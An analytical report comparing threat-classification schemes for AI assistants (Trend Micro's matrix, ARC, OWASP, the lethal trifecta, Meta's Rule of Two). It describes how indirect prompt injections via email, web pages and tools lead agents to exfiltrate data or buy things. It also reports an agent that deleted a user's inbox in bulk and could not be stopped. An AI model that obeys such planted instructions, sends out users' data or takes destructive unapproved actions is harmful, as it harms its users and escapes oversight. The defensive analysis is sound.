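OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Trend Micro compared it with ChatGPT agent in February 2026. The OpenClaw levels below are based on Trend Micro's wording.

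| Scale | ChatGPT agent | OpenClaw | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | It can work without approval for individual actions |
| Required mental shift | 3 | 4 | Users can let it make financial transactions |
| Ecosystem integration | 2 | 3 | It communicates with other agents |
| Agency | 2 | 2 | Both decide how to pursue an objective |
| User knowledge | 2 | 2 | Both learn about the user, but only OpenClaw has persistent memory |
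| Ubiquity | 2 | 2 | Both work on a phone |
| Conversational complexity | 3 | Lower | ChatGPT agent converses better |
| Input and output | 4 and 2 | Lower | ChatGPT agent handles more media |

The first two rows, autonomy and required mental shift, belong together. Trend Micro's *Was OpenClaw über agentenbasierte Assistenten verrät*, the German edition, discusses both under one heading, about manipulation of the agent. An attacker who manipulates an assistant at level 2 for autonomy faces no approval step, and at level 4 for required mental shift the attacker can reach the user's payment apps.

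An assistant acting unsupervised can do damage without an attacker. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Meta's director of AI safety had OpenClaw installed when it suddenly began deleting her inbox in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. No scale in the matrix covers whether a user can stop the assistant from her phone, although the ubiquity scale covers whether she can reach it that way.

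OpenClaw's users also choose the language model that interprets their objectives, which can be ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Its planning level therefore depends partly on their choice. Someone who connects a weaker model has a less capable assistant, but a single profile for "OpenClaw" covers setups with weaker and stronger models alike.

#### What the levels leave out

Persistent memory does not raise OpenClaw's rating on the user-knowledge scale, even though it could let an attacker learn much more about the user. Someone who breaks into an assistant that forgets each session might learn about one trip to Lisbon. If the assistant has kept notes for months, they might learn about every trip, along with the user's employer and the name of the friend who waters the plants. An entry for how many days the assistant keeps information would capture this difference without adding new levels to the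 scale.

More seriously, the matrix omits users' freedom to remove safeguards. Gariuolo argues in *Beyond OpenClaw* that OpenClaw's safety depends less on its code than on how users configure it. They may reuse passwords across services, connect sensitive accounts or give it full access to the computer for convenience.

Users who want safeguards have to add some themselves. IMDA, Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, advises restricting who can post in the channel where OpenClaw takes instructions. The messaging app controls that access, not OpenClaw. IMDA also suggests requiring approval before specific actions. A user who followed this advice could reduce OpenClaw's autonomy to level 1, and Trend Micro's profile would then no longer describe that user's assistant.

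One remedy would be to publish two grades for autonomy, the default level and the highest level a user can set. The second grade matters more to a company, because an employee who installs an assistant without telling anyone is unlikely to have asked which settings are safe. Trend Micro cites a report that one in five organisations had deployed OpenClaw without their IT department's approval.

### Dots and Muse

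In autumn 2026, three large AI companies introduced assistants that keep working between conversations. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Meta launched Muse on 8 September and Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. OpenAI introduced its version, Dots, on 29 September.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a dot as an "always-on" agent with its own cloud computer. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. In October, OpenAI began letting dots text their users unprompted. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves.

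The grades in the next table are estimates from these descriptions. They are not Trend Micro's, and they involved no testing.

| Scale | Estimate for Dots | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Agency | 2 as TrendAI now grades it, 3 on the original scale | Suggests the refund and waits for approval |
| A2 Autonomy | 1 or 2 | The user decides which actions need no approval |
| A3 Task complexity | 5 | Works across apps, from household bills to building a website |
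| A4 Required mental shift | 3 or 4 | Pays, but only after the user approves the purchase |
| B1 Conversational complexity | 4 | Starts conversations for a purpose |
| B2 Input multimodality | At least 1 | Takes text; the rest is unknown |
| B3 Output multimodality | 2 | Helps to create a launch video |
| B4 Ubiquity | 2 | Reachable by text message on a phone |
| C1 Planning and logical reasoning | At least 4 | Plans in several unrelated domains |
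| C2 User knowledge | 2, possibly 3 | Learns what matters to the user; helps rearrange volunteers' shifts, which may involve keeping information about them |
| C3 Ecosystem integration | At least 2, possibly 4 | Uses connected apps and searches websites for better deals |

The uncertainty about ecosystem integration comes as much from the scale as from the product. Level 4 describes a directory of services, but an assistant with a web browser can manage without one. It can search for a taxi company at Lisbon airport and fill in the booking form, which is almost exactly Ciancaglini and colleagues' example of level 4. TrendAI put ChatGPT agent at level 2, although it also had a browser for interacting with websites, according to an earlier OpenAI help page. That grade was two levels too low if using an unfamiliar website counts as discovering a service.

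"Required mental shift" is uncertain because of how dots pay. OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, introduce ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began offering to some American subscribers in November. Before a dot pays, the user sees the merchant, items, total and chosen card, and authorises the purchase with her face or fingerprint. The dot receives a substitute credential instead of the real card number.

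TrendAI left ChatGPT agent at level 3, although it too could buy things after the user confirmed. A dot with Wallet is also at level 3 by that precedent. A grader who counts an approved purchase as a delegated payment would choose level 4. Level 3 makes more sense because it keeps spear phishing on the list, and a thief still has to trick the user to get the card number, since the dot cannot see it.

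Much less is known about Muse's abilities. *Meet OpenAI's "dots* (Fried, 2026) presents Dots as OpenAI's answer to Muse, but competing products can differ in what they do without asking. Faisal calls Muse an always-on assistant, which suggests that it does more than answer requests. That would give it an estimated 1 or 2 for autonomy. The other ten scales should be marked "unknown" until someone tests Muse or grades it from Meta's documentation. Copying the grades for Dots would complete the profile, but almost no evidence would support it.

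### Do the top levels still separate products?

A scale has a ceiling effect when so many of the things it measures reach the top that it no longer distinguishes them. The autonomy scale is already close to this because it has only three levels. OpenClaw is at level 2, and so is a dot for any task its user has allowed it to do alone.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction to buy gift cards in an email, and both assistants follow it. An OpenClaw installation with access to a payment app can buy the cards while its user is asleep. The dot has to show its user the merchant and the total and wait for her fingerprint. She may approve without reading, but she has to be awake. If a grader gives the dot 2 for autonomy and 4 for required mental shift, the same levels as OpenClaw, the profile doesn't show that only the dot needs its user's approval for the purchase, a requirement that can stop the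 theft.

Task complexity has nearly the same problem, because the scale covers the range of a task but not its duration. ChatGPT agent and Dots are both at level 5, and only an assistant that replaces the phone's whole platform would be higher. But OpenAI described ChatGPT agent's tasks as usually taking 5 to 30 minutes, whereas a dot can watch for apartments or look for business leads for as long as its user wants. The longer an assistant runs, the more text from strangers it reads and the longer a mistake can go unnoticed.

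Mainstream assistants are still well below the top of the interaction scales, and none reads brain signals. The unused upper levels do little to help an analyst who wants to know what an attacker could do next year.

User knowledge may distinguish products for longer. Caswell reports in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that ChatGPT now writes a profile of its user, partly from inferences, and that OpenAI acknowledges the summary page may not show all of it. This falls just short of level 4, which requires facts the user does not know about herself, because she may know what ChatGPT infers but never have mentioned it, such as that she is looking for a new job. Still, she cannot easily protect or correct an inference she cannot see. ChatGPT's Health tab, which offers insights from connected medical and fitness data, is closer to Ciancaglini and colleagues' example of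 a band that detects a heart condition.

Trend Micro's researchers do not appear to have revised the matrix since the August 2025 version, which has eleven scales. TrendAI's page *Salvatore Gariuolo* lists his articles up to November 2026 and presents none of them as a new version of the matrix. An article from October 2026 examines how attackers could exploit an assistant's knowledge, influence and ability to act, all of which the matrix already covers.

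Grading autonomy separately for each kind of action would be more useful than adding a level 3, because the makers of assistants now set their safeguards by kind of action. A level 3 would only postpone the problem. ChatGPT agent could browse freely, needed confirmation to buy and could not make bank transfers. A dot can text its user without permission, but needs her approval to request a refund and her face or fingerprint to pay. Separate grades would show an analyst that an attacker in control of a dot can send its user a convincing message but cannot spend her money through Wallet without her approval.

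## How do other schemes classify assistants by what they can do?

The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, sorts AI systems by the kinds of action they can take, such as making payments, searching the web or changing files. It is for organisations that have many AI agents to assess and cannot investigate each one from scratch. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) describe it in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, instead uses six yes-or-no questions in *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025). A developer answers them about an agent, and each yes leads to a set of named threats. Unlike the matrix, neither scheme grades how advanced an ability is.

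### Thirteen capabilities

Khoo and colleagues define capabilities as "the actions that the agentic system can autonomously execute" with the tools and resources it can access. Because the definition includes access, an assistant that could handle payments but has no card has no payment capability under ARC. In the matrix, its profile is the same with or without the card. ARC's definition is closer to what an attacker could do today, but the list of capabilities can change whenever a user connects a new account.

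| Group | Capability | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and goal management | Turn a broad request into steps, and change them when something goes wrong |
| | Agent delegation | Give parts of a job to other agents |
| | Tool use | Choose the best tool for each step |
| Interaction | Natural language communication | Converse with people and write documents |
| | Multimodal understanding and generation | Take in or produce images, audio or video |
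| | Official communication | Publish statements for an organisation without human oversight |
| | Business transactions | Pay, reserve and make other commitments |
| | Internet and search access | Look things up online |
| | Computer use | Move the mouse, click and type |
| | Other programmatic interfaces | Exchange data with outside software |
| Operational | Code execution | Write and run programs |
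| | File and data management | Read, change and organise files and databases |
| | System management | Adjust settings and computing resources |

Khoo and colleagues give three reasons for classifying actions instead of tools. First, tools and actions do not match one to one. Four products they name all let an agent search the web, while a single connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, lets an agent both read proposed changes and submit its own code. Second, classifying by capability lets an organisation demand more of powerful systems than of simple ones. Third, people without technical training can easily see what might go wrong when a program acts.

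The mismatch between tools and actions is a good reason, since an attacker doesn't care which search service delivers his web page. The argument about powerful systems is weaker, because having more capabilities doesn't necessarily make a system riskier. For example, an assistant that can only make payments threatens its user's savings more than one that can chat, draw and search.

Some of the capabilities also cover actions that differ greatly in danger. For example, file and data management includes both reading and deleting files. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* assesses the agency's own fact-checking system, which can only read its database. Because reading counts as file and data management, the assessment still includes the risk of deleted files, but gives it the lowest possible score.

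The official communication capability applies only when no human oversees the message. An organisation that adds an approver therefore removes the capability, much as adding a confirmation button can lower an assistant's agency level in the matrix.

### From capability to control

ARC considers risks from capabilities, components and design. Every agent has four components (a language model, tools, instructions and memory), and every system has three design features (how its agents are connected, what each may access, and how people monitor them). ARC lists the same component and design risks for every system, then adds risks for each capability. It treats memory as a component, so it has no capability for knowing the user. As a result, it lists the same memory risks for a wearable that records conversations all day as for an assistant that remembers a seat preference. Those risks differ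 only once someone scores their impact.

Khoo and colleagues record a source, a failure mode and at least one hazard for each risk. There are three failure modes: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The nine hazards include data breaches, unauthorised control, fraud and physical or psychological harm to users.

Suppose an assistant searches the web for hotels and opens a page where a stranger has hidden instructions. Khoo and colleagues classify the capability as internet and search access and the failure mode as external manipulation. They link this risk to all nine hazards because a manipulated agent can do many kinds of harm. They recommend three controls: filtering for injected instructions, cleaning the page's text before it enters the prompt, and using a search service that returns structured results instead of raw pages.

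For business transactions, the framework recommends that the user confirm each transaction and that the agent only propose payments, which a separate program carries out. The framework sorts controls into three priority levels. An organisation must adopt "cardinal" controls as they stand, may adapt "standard" ones, and should consider "best practice" ones for high-risk systems.

ARC's twenty sources, three failure modes and nine hazards can be combined in 540 ways, many of which make no sense. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support, and their draft register contains 46. This keeps out speculation, but it makes organisations that use ARC slower to anticipate new attacks. They would wait for a study or a real case before listing phishing by lifelike avatars, which Trend Micro's researchers could list as a forecast.

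### How 38 risks become ten

Khoo and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on two imaginary systems. One of them, "Researcher", takes a question, plans an investigation, searches the web and writes a report. It has three capabilities (planning, natural language and internet access), and they count 38 applicable risks. They then score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and keep those with an impact of at least 3 and a likelihood of at least 4. Ten risks remain, with 17 controls. For example, prompt injection through malicious websites has an impact of 4, because the harm can spread beyond the system, and a likelihood of 5, because attackers have done it in practice without any access to the target system.

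"Vibe Coder" builds web applications for people who cannot program and installs them in a test environment. It has seven capabilities, including code execution and system management. Khoo and colleagues count 48 risks and keep the 25 that score at least 3 for both impact and likelihood. They attribute the higher number partly to the riskier capabilities and partly to the lower threshold.

An appendix lists the Researcher's scores. The next table applies other thresholds to them to show how much the threshold matters.

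| Minimum impact | Minimum likelihood | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 (chosen for Researcher) | 9 |
| 3 | 3 (chosen for Vibe Coder) | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 |

Applying Vibe Coder's lower threshold to the Researcher would add no risks to its list, because none of the risks with sufficient impact has a likelihood of exactly 3. Raising the minimum likelihood to 5 would remove more than half of the listed risks, including errors that pass from one agent to the next. Readers cannot test Vibe Coder's list the same way, because the paper gives scores for only one of its risks. That risk, deleted files or database tables, has an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4, so it would also pass the Researcher's stricter threshold.

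The fact-checking system's result depends even less on the threshold. GovTech Singapore scored 35 risks, multiplied impact by likelihood and kept the six with a product above 9. All six score at least 16 and no other risk scores more than 6, so any cut-off from 6 to 15 would have given the same result. In both assessments, the scorers gave almost every risk either a high or a low score, so the individual scores affected the outcome much more than the threshold did.

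For other products, the choice between multiplying the two scores and setting a separate threshold for each could matter a lot. A rare disaster with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 stays on the list under multiplication, with a score of 10, but drops out if both scores must be at least 3. An assistant's maker would presumably want to keep such a risk if it meant an emptied savings account. Multiplying also treats ranks as quantities, which is the same mistake as averaging the matrix's levels.

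The published totals of 38 risks for Researcher and 48 for Vibe Coder are not consistent with the register, which contains only 46. Matching the two systems' capabilities to the register gives 28 risks for Researcher and 37 for Vibe Coder. Two of Researcher's ten remaining risks are numbered 53 and 54, which do not exist in the register, so the totals probably come from an earlier, longer version. The appendix has 28 rows and keeps nine risks. It lists one risk twice, with an impact of 1 the first time and 2 the second, and omits runaway behaviour among agents. The conference version that Khoo and colleagues published in 2026 repeats the published totals, which are best read as illustrations of the procedure.

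A more serious problem is that some low scores depend on controls already in place. Khoo and colleagues give the risk of unsanitised inputs in the Researcher's instructions a likelihood of 1 because the system encloses the user's text in delimiters (symbols marking where it begins and ends). Delimiters are also one of the framework's cardinal controls for that risk. The low score removes the risk from the list, along with the requirement to keep the control. A programmer tidying the prompt a year later could then remove the delimiters without breaking any rule. As with the matrix, it would be safer to record safeguards separately from the scores. A likelihood of 1 also seems optimistic, given David C's doubts about labelling text as data.

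### OWASP's six questions

OWASP writes for developers, architects, security specialists and others who build and defend agents. Version 1.1, from December 2025, describes 17 threats (T1 to T17). It covers only threats that are new or take a different form in agents, and refers readers to other OWASP guides for ordinary software flaws.

The table applies all six questions to an assistant that reads its user's mail and calendar, remembers what she likes, finds hotels, and pays once she confirms. An orchestrator passes the work to a search agent and a payment agent.

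| Question | Answer for the travel assistant | Threats that follow from a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it determine its own steps? | Yes, it works out how to get from a meeting in Lisbon to a booked room | T6 goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviour; T8 untraceable actions |
| 2. Does it rely on stored memory for decisions? | Yes, it remembers that she wants a quiet street | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucinations (false information that spreads and grows) |
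| 3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside services? | Yes, through her mailbox, calendar and card | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution; T16 abuse of the protocols agents use; T17 supply-chain compromise |
| 4. Does it rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services? | Yes, she logs in, and so does the assistant when it opens her accounts | T9 identity spoofing |
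| 5. Does it need human engagement? | Yes, she confirms payments | T10 overwhelming the human; T15 manipulating the human |
| 6. Does it rely on several interacting agents? | Yes, an orchestrator and two others | T12 poisoned communication; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on systems of several agents |

OWASP's scenarios show how some of these threats could affect a user. Under T1, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until an AI travel agent's memory records charter flights as free. Under T2, an attacker alters a booking request so that the assistant reserves 500 seats instead of one. Under T9, hidden instructions make an assistant send malicious emails in its user's name. Under T15, an assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user makes the transfer herself because she trusts the answer.

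The answer to every question is yes for the travel assistant, so all 17 threats apply. Many current assistants will probably get nearly the same result. The questions are a good reminder for a developer, but they distinguish poorly between capable products. For example, an assistant that can spend 20 euros gets the same answers as one that can spend 20,000.

Some answers also remove threats that still apply. An assistant that never checks who is giving it orders does not rely on authentication, so the answer to question 4 is no and identity spoofing drops off the list, although anyone can pose as the assistant's user. A developer would do better to ask whether the assistant *needs* to know whom it is dealing with. Similarly, an assistant that never needs its user's help gets a no to question 5, which removes T15, even though the user may still read its messages and believe them. Conversely,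 adding a confirmation step can make a product safer but add T10 to its list.

OWASP also applies its questions selectively. In its worked example of an office assistant with access to email, files and calendars, it lists 11 threats. They include memory poisoning but not cascading hallucinations, though the same question leads to both. OWASP evidently treated the questions as a source of candidates and then used its judgement, but it did not record why it dropped the others.

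Eight of those 11 threats have examples that involve indirect prompt injection. In one, hidden text makes the assistant search the user's data for secrets and send them to the attacker in a calendar invitation. The eight threats mostly describe different things a hijacked assistant can do, not different ways to hijack it. That helps a defender who wants to limit the consequences, but the threats are not separate weaknesses.

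OWASP recommends controls for each threat and arranges them in six playbooks, each divided into prevention, response and monitoring. For T10, it suggests automating low-risk approvals and limiting notifications so that people can focus on reviewing the important requests. For T15, it suggests restricting the assistant's ability to display links. Only the assistant's maker or operator can apply most of these measures.

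Unlike the matrix's levels, the threat numbers do not indicate rank, so OWASP can add a threat at the end without changing the others. It seems to have added T17, which covers supply chains, this way, because the document still has a passage explaining why supply chains are not a separate threat.

### The three schemes compared

| | Digital Assistant Matrix | ARC | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it classifies | The whole assistant, as its user sees it | A system's actions, components and design | Threats, which an analyst reaches through questions about an agent's design |
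| Graded or yes-or-no? | Graded, on scales of numbered levels | Yes-or-no for capabilities; 1 to 5 for each risk's impact and likelihood | Yes-or-no |
| Intended user | Analysts who track or compare assistants | An organisation's governance team and developers | Developers, architects and security specialists |
| Do controls follow? | No | Yes, with three priorities | Yes, for each threat and in six playbooks |
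| Can it describe future products? | Yes, including abilities nobody has built | Planned systems, but only with capabilities already on the list | Planned agents, if the developer knows their design |

The number of threats a scheme produces is a poor measure of how thorough it is. ARC's published register gives the travel assistant 34 risks, or 38 if its calendar and mailbox count as file and data management, which is unclear. ARC's total includes hateful content and copyright infringement, which are not among OWASP's 17 threats. The matrix can assign at most nine threats, however capable the assistant is.

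ARC fits personal assistants less well than office systems. Its "official communication" category, for example, covers messages that represent an organisation. No category exactly matches emailing a hotel in a user's name, though such emails can also make promises the user did not intend.

Khoo and colleagues criticise security frameworks such as OWASP's as too complex for developers without security training, and say that the frameworks' controls rely heavily on human oversight. The criticism about complexity is fairer for OWASP's playbooks, which include measures such as "probabilistic truth-checking", than for its six questions, which are not hard to answer. Khoo and colleagues themselves recommend human approval for high-impact actions under several risks.

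Trend Micro, the company behind the matrix, is one of the OWASP project's supporters, and one of the listed contributors is a Trend Micro employee. OWASP says sponsors get no special say in how the project is run, but its document is not completely independent of Trend Micro, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated organizations would be.

Like the matrix, ARC has changed since it first appeared. GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, the project's home page, dates the framework to July 2025. The fact-checking assessment on the same site uses an earlier list that includes reasoning as a capability and combines tool use with delegation. LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a catalogue entry, lists 46 risks and 108 controls for the December 2025 version. ARC is separate from Singapore's Model AI Governance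 Framework for Agentic AI, although the names are similar. MLex (2026) reports that the government updated that framework to version 1.5 in May 2026, with feedback from more than 60 companies and new guidance on agents' identities and automation bias.

### Autonomy levels and automated diagrams

Harang and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA proposed a simpler scale in 2025, with four levels of autonomy. At level 0, one request leads to one call to a model. At level 1, one request starts several calls in a fixed order. At level 2, the model makes choices at fixed points, and at level 3 it decides freely what to call and when to stop. The levels reflect how predictable the flow of data is. At the lower levels, an engineer can trace the paths in advance and see whether a stranger's text could reach a sensitive tool. At level 3 there are too many paths to trace, so the researchers recommend taint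 tracing, in which software marks untrusted data and everything it influences, and requires a check before marked data can affect a sensitive action.

ChatGPT agent and OpenClaw would presumably both be at level 3 on NVIDIA's scale, because both work out their own steps. TrendAI's autonomy scale separates them, because only ChatGPT agent asks for approval by default. An analyst therefore cannot convert one scale to the other. Engin and Hand propose tracking decision authority, process autonomy and accountability on continuous scales, with stricter oversight above certain thresholds. Khoo and colleagues find this appealing but think the quantities and thresholds are hard to set in practice.

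ASTRIDE does not classify assistants by capability. It adds a seventh category to STRIDE, for attacks on AI agents. Its distinctive feature is automation. Several models list threats from a diagram of the system, and another model combines their lists. Bandara and colleagues trained the models that read diagrams using about 1,200 synthetic records, a sixth of which they set aside for testing. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in an example diagram; afterwards it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use. Their claim that the system is accurate has little support so far. They present examples like this one but no overall rate of threats found or missed, and they report signs of overfitting, so the models may do worse on diagrams unlike those they trained on.

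### Does one scheme find more threats than another?

None of the works discussed here tests one scheme against another. In their comparison, Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that ARC has had no empirical evaluation and say that OWASP's guide has had no formal evaluation.

The closest thing to a trial is a small pilot of ARCvisor, a web tool that uses language models to help apply ARC. The models suggest a system's capabilities and score its risks, and a person checks the results. In *ARCvisor*, Foo, Khoo and Lee (2025) report that participants from their own organisation rated its usability 4.8 out of 5 and its accuracy 4.4. All of them thought it cut the time for an assessment by more than half. One participant found that it had missed a capability, which is a serious error because the assessment then also omits every risk attached to that capability. The pilot shows that a few colleagues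 liked the tool, but their ratings cannot account for threats that both they and the tool missed.

A proper trial would give the same assistant to separate teams, one for each scheme, and compare the threats each team lists with the attacks that independent testers manage to carry out. Until someone does this, a rough substitute is to check whether each scheme has entries that match known or proposed attacks.

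| Attack | The matrix's nine threats | ARC's register | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in a calendar title makes the assistant open a window | No clear entry | Injection through files or data, if a calendar counts as data | T2, T6 |
| An injected instruction stays in memory and keeps promoting an investment | Partly, as social engineering | Poisoned memory | T1 |
| An attacker gets one agent to recruit another with greater powers | No entry | Manipulative use of delegated agents | T3, T14 |
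| A malicious skill imitates a legitimate one | Skill squatting, trojan skill | Tool poisoning | T17 |
| A fraudster's avatar poses as the user's assistant | Avatar phishing | No entry | T9, loosely |
| A user approves a harmful action because she has stopped reading the requests | No entry | No entry | T10 |

OWASP has an entry for all six attacks, but six hand-picked attacks cannot show that it finds more threats in general, and broad categories match almost anything. The gaps in the matrix and ARC are more informative. The matrix has abilities that correspond to the first three attacks, so its profile would show that the assistant is exposed, but its list of threats does not name what might happen. ARC recommends human approval as a safeguard for several risks, but does not list the risk that people approve requests without reading them.

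## What do combined, hidden or changing tools add to the threat?

Most of the schemes compared so far assess an assistant's abilities one at a time. ARC's register, for example, links each of its capability risks to a single capability. But many attacks need several abilities together, so an assistant can be dangerous even if each of its tools is harmless alone. A grade can also be wrong because a tool does more than its description states, or because someone added a tool after the assistant was graded.

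### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) names the best-known dangerous combination of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry stolen data. An attacker has no easy way into an assistant that never reads anything from strangers, and nothing to steal from one that holds no private data. If an assistant has all three capabilities, one hidden instruction can make it collect the data and send it out.

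A mailbox can supply all three by itself, because anyone can write to it, it holds private messages, and it can send them on. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant to say that its user wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted.

Willison worries most about people who combine tools themselves through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. Each maker can secure its own tool, but none controls the combination. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant for the latest social media posts about a conference. One post contains an instruction to read a configuration file on the user's computer, which holds the user's access keys, and email it to the attacker. The assistant does this with three legitimate tools. The researchers examined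 12,230 publicly listed tools on 1,360 servers and found that 8.7% of the tools, and 27.2% of the servers, could play a part in such an attack. These figures don't show how many assistants are exposed, because the study counted the tools available rather than the combinations people had installed.

The ability to send data out is easy to overlook. Even an assistant that only reads web pages may have it, because a tool can leak data by requesting a web address or loading an image whose address contains the stolen text. Anthropic tried to prevent this by letting its Claude assistant open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. According to Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Ayush Paul found that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. His website contained instructions for Claude to find its user's profile by clicking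 through the alphabet, one letter per link. Paul could then read the user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude had followed. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began rolling out to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, also restricts sending by limiting the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison approves of it because the limits don't depend on the judgement of an AI model, which an attacker might also fool.

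### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta turned the idea into a design rule in October 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state (delete a file or book a room, for instance) or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these properties in one session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task needs all three in one session, a person must supervise, for example by approving actions, or the developer must have another reliable check. Property C is broader than the sending ability in the trifecta, so the rule covers harmful actions as well as data theft.

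Meta illustrates the rule with a mail assistant. An attacker sends the assistant's user a spam message containing an instruction to collect the inbox's contents and forward them.

| Properties | How the assistant works | What the spam message achieves |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends, but can write to anyone | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
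| A and C | Reads and sends any mail, but in a test environment with no sensitive data | The model may obey, but has nothing worth stealing |
| A and B | Reads the whole inbox, but sends only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft | The model may collect the messages, but cannot deliver them to the attacker |
| A, B and C | Reads the whole inbox and writes to anyone without asking | The attacker receives the inbox |

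Only the A and B version would be much use as a mail assistant. The A and C version cannot access its user's real mail, and the B and C version ignores new senders, such as a hotel the user has never stayed at. The B and C version also fails if the attacker takes over a friend's account or a friend innocently forwards the attacker's text.

Meta allows an agent to swap properties during a session if the order prevents the attack. For example, an agent can start with A and C to use the internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A hostile instruction may still be in its context by then, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

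### Objections to the rule

Many useful assistants need all three properties. To book a hotel, an assistant reads strangers' web pages, uses its owner's calendar and card, and makes a reservation. Meta's example of a travel assistant stays within A and B by asking the user to confirm every action and not visiting web addresses it composed itself. That works for a single booking, but less well for an assistant like Dots, which keeps working between conversations. Meta concedes that background tasks are hard to fit into the rule.

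User approval may also be a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands that a programming agent wanted to run. At one point in each session, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check built into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, blocked 89% of the same commands.

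The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and people may look harder at a payment than at a line of code. Even so, a designer who assumes a confirmation button takes care of property C is relying on users to do something that most people in this test did not do. How carefully people check may also depend on what they are asked to approve. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Asking once about a whole plan might therefore get more attention than asking thirty times about its steps, though many of the rejected plans were probably just unhelpful.

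An automatic check could perhaps replace the person. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models with the check switched on. That is a strong result, but the attacks were tuned to an older Claude model, and an attacker could tune them to a current one. Willison wants more independent confirmation and suggests an attack that might still work, in which the first step in a software package's instructions for running its tests is to download a second, malicious package.

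A different objection is that some harms need only two properties. Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025) pointed out in *Prompt injection* that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk".

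Ayzenberg's reply preserves the rule but makes B and C overlap. An assistant that can open a flat's windows has B, because the windows matter to the user's safety, and C, because it can change them. For harmful actions, the Rule of Two therefore simply means that an assistant that can change anything important must not act unsupervised while it reads text from strangers.

Sometimes processing untrusted input (A) is enough to cause harm on its own, as with the calendar invitations that made Gemini give false information. Meta regards misinformation as a less serious outcome that the rule does not address, but a false investment tip could cost a user more than a leaked email.

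### Why separate scales miss the combination

The matrix can express combinations, since a threat applies only if the assistant is in range on every scale relevant to that threat. But no scale measures any of the three properties separately. Ecosystem integration covers both incoming and outgoing connections, and user knowledge measures what the assistant learns about its user rather than which files it can open.

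Suppose two assistants read their users' mail and look up hotels on the web. The first can write only to people in the address book and open only a fixed list of booking sites, while the second can write to anyone and open any page. Both chain several sources, so both are at level 2 for ecosystem integration, and they could have the same levels on the other scales too. Yet an attacker can steal a user's mail much more easily through the second.

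Checking tools one by one has a similar weakness, which Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Let *r* be the ability to read the user's files, *s* the ability to send a message to any address, and *f* the forbidden result, the delivery of the files to a stranger. One rule connects them: *r* and *s* together make *f* possible. If cl(*X*) is everything an agent can reach from a set of abilities *X* by applying such rules, then:

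- cl({*r*}) = {*r*}
- cl({*s*}) = {*s*}
- cl({*r*, *s*}) = {*r*, *s*, *f*}

An agent with only *r* passes a safety check, and so does an agent with only *s*, but the two working together fail. An ordinary diagram, with arrows from one ability to another, cannot represent this rule without an extra node for the pair, because neither *r* nor *s* leads to *f* alone. Spera uses a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several abilities. The lethal trifecta would be an arrow that starts from three abilities.

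Spera made the counterexample as small as possible, and acknowledges that security specialists have studied combined privileges for decades. Spera also analysed 900 recorded runs from public collections of multi-tool tasks, and 42.6% of them contained a step with several prerequisites. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that such dependencies are common but not how often they are dangerous.

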